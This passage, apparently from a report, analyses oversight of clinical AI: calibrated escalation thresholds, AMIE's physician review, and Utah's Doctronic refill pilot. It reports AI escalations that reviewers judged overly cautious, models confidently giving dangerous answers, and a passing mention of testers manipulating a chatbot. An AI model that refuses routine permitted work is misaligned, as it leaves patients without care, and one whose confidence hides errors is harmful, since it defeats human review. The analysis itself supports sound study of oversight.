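None of these studies compares fixed rules with a strong current model. Lu and colleagues used small models and Noora Health used Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far weaker than today's best. A stronger model would help both designs, because it would also extract facts more accurately, but it could not make up for gaps in the rules.

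Suppose the extractor misses the decisive symptom in 2% of emergencies, and the rules fail to cover 10% of the rest. The system then misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8% of emergencies. Halving the extraction errors with a better model reduces this only to 10.9%. A model that makes the decision itself is not limited by gaps in the rules, because it can recognise an emergency that no rule covers, but it may also miss one that a rule does cover.

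A fair test would therefore use one strong model in four versions. The first would decide alone, and the second would decide with the written rules in its prompt. In the third, the model would extract facts for a rule program, and in the fourth it could also raise the urgency the program set. All four should read the same real messages and choose from the same actions. Leaving out the second version would repeat the common mistake of crediting the rule program with an improvement that comes from writing the rules down.

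The test should report missed emergencies and false alarms separately, and give separate results for symptoms that no rule covers. It should include rephrased messages, forged guidelines and conversations in which the patient mentions the decisive symptom late. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) finds that models tend to stick to the patient's first complaint, and a rule program might avoid this if the extractor updates the facts after each message. The researchers could measure how easy each version is to repair by correcting one known error and counting how many previously correct answers change.

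Such a test would need many more emergencies than Noora Health's 147. Researchers would need roughly 2,500 emergencies per version to distinguish reliably between catching 81% and catching 84%, or fewer if every version reads the same messages. They would also need agreement on what counts as an emergency. Noora Health's two clinicians gave the same label to only 83% of messages, so some apparent errors are cases on which clinicians disagree.

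## When should the system abstain and hand the case to a person?

Rules can't cover every symptom and models are wrong about some patients, so a clinical AI system needs a way to abstain (decline to decide a case it can't handle reliably) and escalate the case to a person. Some designs abstain when the software's confidence is low. Others always leave certain decisions, such as a diagnosis, to a clinician.

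### Calibration

A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence figures. A model is well calibrated if those figures match how often it is right, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. To check this, a clinic can group past decisions by confidence and calculate the percentage of each group that was correct. The table shows invented results for 1,000 decisions by an AI that renews blood-pressure prescriptions.

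| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| 90% | 300 | 267 | 89% |
| 70% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% |

The gap between the model's stated and actual accuracy is largest in the top row, where the software is most likely to act alone. The model made 12 errors in those 400 decisions, while its stated confidence implied two. The average gap is only 1.7 percentage points, so the model looks well calibrated overall.

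Good calibration alone is also not enough. The model was right in 85% of the 1,000 decisions, so if it had reported 85% confidence every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated overall. But those scores would have been useless for deciding which cases to escalate, because they would have been the same for right and wrong answers.

### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on the losses from a mistake and from a review. Let *p* be the probability that the software's action is right, *C* the loss from a wrong action and *R* the loss from a review by a person. These losses can include money, staff time and harm to the patient, as long as they are measured on the same scale.

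If the software acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If a person reviews the case and corrects any mistake, the cost is *R*. Acting alone is therefore worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *R*, or *p* > 1 − *R*/*C*.

With *R* = 10 and *C* = 2,000, the threshold is 1 − 10/2,000 = 99.5%. It would be 90% if a mistake cost 100 and 99.99% if a mistake cost 100,000, so a clinic should not use one threshold for every drug.

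The model in the table gives a confidence of 99.5% in 400 cases but is right in only 97% of them. At 2,000 per error, acting without review costs an average of 0.03 × 2,000 = 60 per case, and a review costs 10. Over the 400 cases, the errors cost 24,000, while reviewing every case would have cost 4,000.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error, but real reviewers miss many. Review is worth less if the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of errors, so the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/(*c* × *C*). With *c* = 40%, it is 98.75%.

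Whoever decides how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake also decides which mistakes the system will make. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on records from Nigerian health centres. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred all 100 emergencies to hospital immediately, but it also referred 19 of the 40 patients whom the health centre could have treated. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, referred only two of those 40 but gave 77 of the emergencies a same-day referral instead of an immediate one.

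Gabriel and Olawuyi work for the company that supplies triage software to such centres. They report that Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest cost of the three models when hospitals are nearly full, but that sending every patient to hospital immediately had a lower cost than any of the models when missed emergencies matter most. The counts are more reliable than these rankings, because the costs they report for a third, balanced scenario do not match their own cost table. Half the invented patients were emergencies, a far higher share than a health centre would normally see, which understates the burden of unnecessary referrals.

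### Models can be confident in dangerous answers

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured how well a model's confidence separates right answers from dangerous ones. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked which wrong options could cause serious harm. They measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and calculating how consistently the model answered.

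When the model answered without outside information, its confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers. The model's confidence was at least 80% in two-thirds of them, so a system that escalated only answers with confidence below 80% would have missed those errors.

A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, so the consistency of its answers doesn't measure the probability that they are right. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions.

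Better information helped much more. When the prompt included a clinician's explanation that supported the correct answer, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% of answers. This is a best case, because the clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the answers. Many of the models were small, and today's best would probably make fewer errors. A clinic would still need to check whether a model's confidence drops when it is wrong.

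### Two kinds of uncertainty

A clinician cannot tell from a low confidence score why a recommendation is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data. An AI trained mostly on older adults may have almost no data on 19-year-olds with a transplanted kidney, so it has little basis for choosing their blood-pressure drug. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the clinical decision. For example, two drugs may suit a patient equally well, and more training data would not settle the choice.

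LaRocco and colleagues argue that what the clinician sees on screen should depend on the source of the uncertainty. If medical knowledge is uncertain, the software can usefully list the competing options and the evidence for each. If the model lacks relevant data, the software should indicate this and show only the patient's clinical facts.

Software cannot always tell the two kinds apart. LaRocco and colleagues list several techniques that try to, but they acknowledge that real cases often mix both. In a simpler situation, the record lacks a fact about the patient, such as a recent potassium level. The software can then ask for it or request a test before taking up a prescriber's time.

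### What prescribers said they would accept

LaRocco and colleagues propose three minimum requirements for AI that prescribes without a clinician approving each case:

- **Calibrated thresholds:** the software acts only if a calibrated confidence figure is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a clinician.
- **Separate handling of the two uncertainties:** an escalated case shows whether the model lacks data or the medicine is unclear.
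- **Inferential transparency:** the software records its reasoning and confidence for each decision, so that others can audit it and assign responsibility if a patient is harmed. Average accuracy figures published before release do not meet this requirement.

In a survey of 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe, few supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

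| Type of prescription | Support for non-complex patients | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for passing on uncertain cases. Some of them may not permit it even with one, because the question offered no answer for people who oppose AI prescribing in any form, and the table suggests that many respondents oppose it.

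Respondents also rated the safety of two systems on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as a system that never escalates. The system with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents thus considered unreliable escalation less safe than none, perhaps because people would trust it. They disagreed on who should set the escalation threshold, but only 5.3% chose the AI company.

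The answers about the screen partly supported the proposal. When several drugs were medically defensible, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the options with confidence values and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. When the model had seen few similar patients, 46.9% wanted only the data, but 36.9% still wanted the options.

Respondents also rated how responsible each of five parties was for a serious drug reaction, on a scale from 0 to 5. In all four scenarios, the average score for the three organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) was higher than the average for the two individuals (the clinician and the patient). But patients received the lowest score in every scenario, even though they had consented to the use of AI, so the average for individuals can be low even when the clinician's score is high.

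The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with the prescription. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the software communicates its uncertainty. But the clinicians in these scenarios had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which is reason enough to hold them more responsible, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

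The survey measures opinion, not patient safety. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and nobody tested whether the three requirements prevent errors. The results do suggest that a hospital would struggle to introduce such a system without those requirements.

### Do these requirements remove the autonomy?

LaRocco and colleagues claim that a system meeting their requirements loses much of what "autonomy" usually means and is more like closely supervised decision support. This depends on how many cases the system escalates. The description fits a system that passes 95% of cases to a prescriber, but if the system passes on only 5%, the other 95% of prescriptions still take effect without anyone approving them first.

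The requirements do not fix the share of cases the system decides alone. With a confidence threshold of 99.5%, the hypothetical renewal service would act alone in 400 of 1,000 cases, and a better model could do so in 900 under the same rules. A record of the model's reasoning would not stop a wrong prescription, because an auditor reads it after the patient has received the drug. The requirements do change who controls the limits of the system's authority. If a clinical board sets the threshold, it decides when the AI may act, although the model's own confidence still determines which cases meet the threshold.

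LaRocco and colleagues discuss the objection that regulators could instead limit the software to a narrow, low-risk task. They reply that an autonomous prescriber still needs an auditable signal for each decision. But limits on scope, unlike confidence thresholds, work even when the confidence figures are wrong. For example, a ban on issuing new prescriptions still holds when the model is badly calibrated.

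### AMIE: an interview without advice

Google DeepMind tested a limit of this kind on AMIE, a research chatbot that interviews patients. In Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, the AI never gives individual medical advice, however confident it is. The study defines this as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, works in four steps:

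1. One model interviews the patient by text. It keeps a private list of possible diagnoses to guide its questions.
2. A second model checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times.
3. The software writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

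The physician can do this review hours later, so the patient can start the interview without waiting for a physician to be free. In terms of the threshold formula, the clinic pays for a review of every case, so it does not need calibrated confidence to choose which cases to review.

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all of whom followed the same restriction. Actors played patients in 60 invented cases and typed their answers. Twenty experienced physicians then supervised the results without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the outcome.

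| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient approved, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Favourable rating of the overall result | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE also asked about more danger signs, covering 64% of those on the examiners' lists, while neither group of clinicians covered more than 52%. Supervising it took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

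The comparison does not show that g-AMIE is better than these clinicians in normal practice. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, could not see or hear the patient, and had to withhold advice they normally give. A language model also scored the leading diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The supervising physicians improved the results less than the design would suggest. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The independent raters judged the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, though some of this may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. The physicians did consistently correct invented details, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. In interviews, the physicians said they wanted more ways to contact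 the patient directly.

Some errors were hard to spot from the note alone. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

The ban on advice is also hard to define. Three people who labelled messages from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on only 80% of them. Taken literally, the definition seems to count even telling a patient to call an ambulance as advice. A clinic using this design would need danger-sign rules that override the ban, because a patient with chest tightness cannot wait for a physician to read the note in the afternoon.

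### AMIE with real patients

A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a different version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston and recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent care visits. The Lancet has since published the study, according to a post on Google's blog, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

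Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, before their own clinician had seen the conversation. A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or distress. The study therefore does not test g-AMIE's delayed review.

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors made three additions: a question to rule out an emergency, advice on when to seek emergency care, and a correction to the date of an operation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their visit, and ranked it first for 55. Independent physicians found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's treatment plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

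These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and staff had already screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would have sent a patient who did. No stops occurred in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose during the conversations, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and was not associated with accuracy. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would not have picked out AMIE's mistakes.

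AMIE's handover to the clinician often failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email these documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. The patients still saw a clinician, but in a system that waits for approval, patients would get no answer until a clinician read the note.

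### New patients and rare errors

Confidence figures can become unreliable when a system moves to new patients or when its sources of information change. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. When Wind and colleagues gave models reports from a multi-step search of a radiology website, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the share of high-risk errors with at least 80% confidence also rose, from about 67% to 78%. A clinic that added such a search and kept its old threshold could let a larger share of the remaining dangerous errors through.

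A high confidence threshold is hard to verify because errors above it are rare. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.5%, a clinic would have to check 598 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes. If the renewal service makes 400 high-confidence decisions a month and staff check one in ten, this would take 15 months, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. The clinic would also need a separate sample of this size for each group of patients it wanted to verify, such as people with kidney disease.

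The clinic has to draw this sample from the decisions that the software made alone. Escalated cases show how well the software identifies difficult patients, but not its mistakes with patients it classified as easy. Some mistakes, such as prescribing a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, take time to appear, so a quick check of the record will not find them all.

### When nobody is free to answer

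Abstention protects patients only if someone takes the case. If a service receives 1,000 requests a day and escalates 10% of them, and each escalated request takes a prescriber six minutes, the clinic needs ten hours of prescriber time a day. One prescriber working eight hours would leave 20 requests unreviewed each day, and after five working days 100 patients would be waiting.

Live supervision needs even more staff. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, where a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. They argue that the number of available clinicians limits how far such systems can grow. Delayed review makes scheduling easier, but somebody still has to read every case.

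Other designs try to reduce escalations over time. ASHABot, which Vedadi and colleagues also describe, answers questions from community health workers in India. If it cannot answer, it sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The system then adds what it learns to its knowledge base. This helps with recurring questions, but not with decisions that depend on one patient's condition.

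A long queue also changes the threshold, because *R* must then include the harm from waiting for a review. If delay raises *R* from 10 to 100, the formula lowers the threshold from 99.5% to 95%, and the software acts alone more often just when the clinic is short of staff. The arithmetic is correct, but a clinic that let the threshold fall as the queue grew would be using the AI to cover a staffing gap without having decided to. It could instead keep the threshold constant, limit how many requests it accepts, and send cases left unanswered after a set time to another clinician.

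## When may software act without a person approving each decision?

Short-staffed clinics have a reason to let software act alone, and in a few areas of medicine it already does. The best-established examples are screening for diabetic eye disease and automated insulin delivery. Utah is now testing whether an AI can also renew prescriptions.

### Eye screening: refer, or test again in a year

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and people often notice nothing until their sight is at risk. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph both eyes. The result is a referral to an eye specialist if the software detects more than mild retinopathy, and a repeat test in 12 months otherwise.

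The software cannot choose a treatment. It is only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. People with symptoms such as blurred vision need a specialist instead, as do pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. Staff then try again and refer the patient if that also fails.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. It compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre, whose graders had more detailed images than the software did. The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease, correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and produced a result for 96.1% of participants.

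Suppose a practice screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. At these rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and it would also refer about 84 healthy people. Missing 13 in 100 would be unacceptable for heart attacks, but it is more tolerable for retinopathy because the disease usually develops over years and the next test may catch a missed case if the patient comes back.

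The best evidence of benefit is that more patients complete screening. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an AI eye test during a clinic visit or to a referral for an ordinary examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, but only 22% of the referral group completed the examination. Even if an AI test misses some cases that an ordinary examination would catch, it can therefore find more disease overall because more patients complete it.

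These results do not carry over to every product. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, and the share of disease they detected ranged from 51% to 86%. Poor images are another common problem. A Google system that Beede and colleagues (2020) studied in Thai clinics rejected 21% of the images, often because of bad lighting. Rejecting these images protected patients from a wrong result, but it could also send them on a long trip to a specialist they did not need.

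### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Automated delivery systems combine a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that adjusts the dose. A program that does this every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so no clinician could approve each one.

Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops the insulin if the prediction is too low, and increases it if the prediction is too high. It can also give an extra correction dose, at most once an hour. The user still has to enter meals and can take over at any time. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to a rate that the user and clinician programmed.

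Brown and colleagues (2019) tested the system in a six-month trial of 168 people aged 14 to 71. Those who used it spent 71% of the day in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed.

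Parts other than the dosing program can also fail. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. The FDA listed 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings that were too low. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. Many of the people affected may have been adjusting their own doses, but an automated pump acting on these readings would also withhold insulin from someone who needed it. Returning to a preset rate, which helps when the signal is missing, does not help when the signal is wrong but plausible.

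### daGOAT: prescribing subject to a veto

In the daGOAT trial (2025), an algorithm that forecasts severe acute graft-versus-host disease prescribed a drug to prevent it, and physicians could veto the decision. In this disease, immune cells from a stem-cell donor attack the recipient's body.

When physicians can veto an algorithm's decisions, its authority depends on how the veto works. If a physician has to look at each case before treatment starts, the physician is in effect approving each decision. If treatment goes ahead unless somebody objects, the algorithm decides every case that no physician examines closely. Either way, the patients' results come from the algorithm and the physicians together. To credit the algorithm alone, researchers would need to know how often physicians used the veto and whether they were right.

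### Utah: what the refill software may do

Doctronic, the start-up whose public chatbot was manipulated by testers in January 2026, also runs a closely watched test of autonomous prescribing. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for the state's residents. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

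The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 eligible drugs includes birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It also includes some riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

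A request goes through several checks:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity. If it cannot, the request ends there and the patient gets an email address for technical support.
3. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician.
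4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

The pharmacist receives a prescription labelled as AI-generated and can refer any concern directly to a Doctronic physician. This is a check by someone outside the company, but the pharmacist usually has little reason to stop the prescription, because it is valid and for a drug the patient already takes.

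The third check can miss a doctor's decision to stop a drug, as in the hypothetical renewal service example, where a hospital had just stopped a patient's tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledges in a memo that a prescription can still look active in pharmacy records after a doctor has stopped the drug. Surescripts would show a newly prescribed dose, but it might not show that a drug had been stopped. If it doesn't, the software depends on the patient to mention the change.

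### How many cases physicians review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases, but published accounts differ on the details. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while the pharmacy publication Drug Topics (2026) describes a review of the first 250 requests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two.

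The agreement contradicts all three. Phase one covers the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take, and phase two covers every renewal decision for the next 1,000. The 10% figure resembles the sampling planned for phase three. The state can amend the plan in writing, but its April 2026 letter still described phase two as a review soon after each prescription.

A second Utah pilot with a similar structure allows the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company's software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne.

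| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | First 100 patients: a physician approves every prescription before it is sent |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | 500 patients: a physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review a sample each week |

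Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to the latest published report of its phase, so a physician was still approving every renewal. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The agreement was for 12 months from 24 October 2025, so the pilot could continue beyond those 12 months only if the state granted the single extension allowed.

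### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. A second physician reviewed that 9%. In 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended renewal, at least one physician considered it appropriate.

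The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Reviewers agreed with 69% of these escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
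| AI escalated, physician called it overly cautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but they were judging their employer's product. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The 91% figure is more useful than the 97% figure, which is also biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. A second physician could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and wanted more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 596 of the 720 recommendations, or 83%.

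The state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, make a better argument. They report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If two competent physicians often differ over whether a renewal needs a blood test first, the AI cannot always agree with both. The slides also describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

Doctronic and the state seem to have drawn different conclusions from the escalations. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in text quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Evidence from the cautious version would not fully apply to a more permissive one. The plan's phases are measured by number of patients, and it has no provision for restarting the count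 after a major update.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a physician has to check for side effects and interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

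The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. It adds that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. The state also invited the board to help assess the results.

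Physician approval is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not answer the board's objection to later phases, because the pilot is meant to find out whether that approval can be removed. Approval also does not guarantee that phase one is safe, since the experiments on clinician review found that physicians often accept wrong recommendations.

The board's complaint about consultation also had merit. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised some of the eligible drugs, the state proposed in a 6 May memo to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The experts who approved the original list had left flecainide on it. The state also proposed adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners, and blood tests and visits for some other drugs. It later reported in slides that one drug had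 been removed, presumably flecainide.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with the state's argument, in the same memo, that the AI did not need patients' full medical records because the list already excluded the drugs for which recent clinical data matter most. A few pages later, the state proposed requiring current laboratory values for blood thinners and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why. Patients who refuse both could still get a renewal.

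The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. It argued that agreement between the AI and reviewers does not by itself establish safety. It wanted evaluations to check whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or treats some groups of patients worse than others. It also pointed out that a refill request can lead somebody to notice that an illness is getting worse.

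Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in JAMA Health Forum, raised a related concern in March: doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups on other health problems. The critique also objected that there were no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing results. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and published some results.

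### Running out of tablets is also dangerous

Supporters of the pilot compare it with leaving patients without a refill. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment may miss doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack (Medical Economics (2026)). According to the state's memo, one survey found that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

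The usual refill process is also less thorough than the board's letter implies. According to the memo, busy practices often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might be an improvement.

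The state concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A local pharmacist may remember the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also treats long-term illness, where missing test results matter most.

The size of the benefit is unknown. Doctronic cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, the company's other chief executive, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that share includes people who cannot afford the drug, and a faster refill does not help them. Drug Topics points out that patients without internet access may also gain little. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

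### What an absence of harm can prove

According to the same status page, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the state. This is good news, but a small pilot can easily miss a rare harm.

If each case has the same probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero harms at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

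*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if no serious harm occurred in either supervised phase, the pilot therefore could not rule out a true rate of about one in 400, though this would not be evidence that the rate is that high.

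The evidence would be weaker than the table suggests, because in the first 250 cases a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes a tablet. Only the 1,000 patients in phase two test the AI acting alone, which leaves a limit of 0.30%. The AI also escalates some requests. If it approved 72% of all requests, 1,000 patients with one request each would produce 720 autonomous renewals, and the limit would rise to 0.42%.

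The danger also differs between drugs. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and some drugs may have no patients at all. If ten of the 250 took a blood thinner and none came to harm, the true rate of serious harm for that group could still be as high as 26%. Requiring 250 reviews in each drug class, as some accounts claim the agreement did, would have produced much better evidence about the riskier drugs.

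Finally, the formula is accurate only if somebody notices every harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who bleeds after an unsuitable renewal will go to a hospital, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. If the company learns of only half of these harms, the highest plausible rate roughly doubles.

### Why a narrow task is not enough

Eye screening, insulin delivery, the daGOAT algorithm and Utah's refills all restrict the software to a few actions for a defined group of patients, and each has a fallback. The tasks differ more in how quickly and reliably errors are detected.

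| Task | What the software may do | Fallback | What reveals an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Refer, or schedule another test | Referral if the images are poor | A specialist's examination, or the next test |
| Insulin delivery | Change the dose within limits | Preset rate; the user takes over | Glucose readings, within minutes or hours |
| daGOAT | Prescribe a preventive drug | A physician's veto | Whether the patient develops the disease |
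| Utah's refills | Renew an existing prescription | A physician takes the case | A later illness, if somebody links it to the renewal |

An insulin pump gets new information every few minutes and can correct a bad dose, as long as the sensor works. The eye-screening trial compared each result with better images that independent experts had graded. Utah's pilot has no comparable standard. Its main measure is whether a physician agrees with the AI, and the physician judges the case from information the AI gathered.

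Suppose a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription, but the patient does not know it and the AI has no recent blood test. The AI recommends renewal, and the physician, who reads the same answers, agrees. The pilot counts this as a success, although the drug may now be harmful. Comparing the two decisions can reveal a problem when they differ, but not a problem that neither the AI nor the physician has the information to detect.

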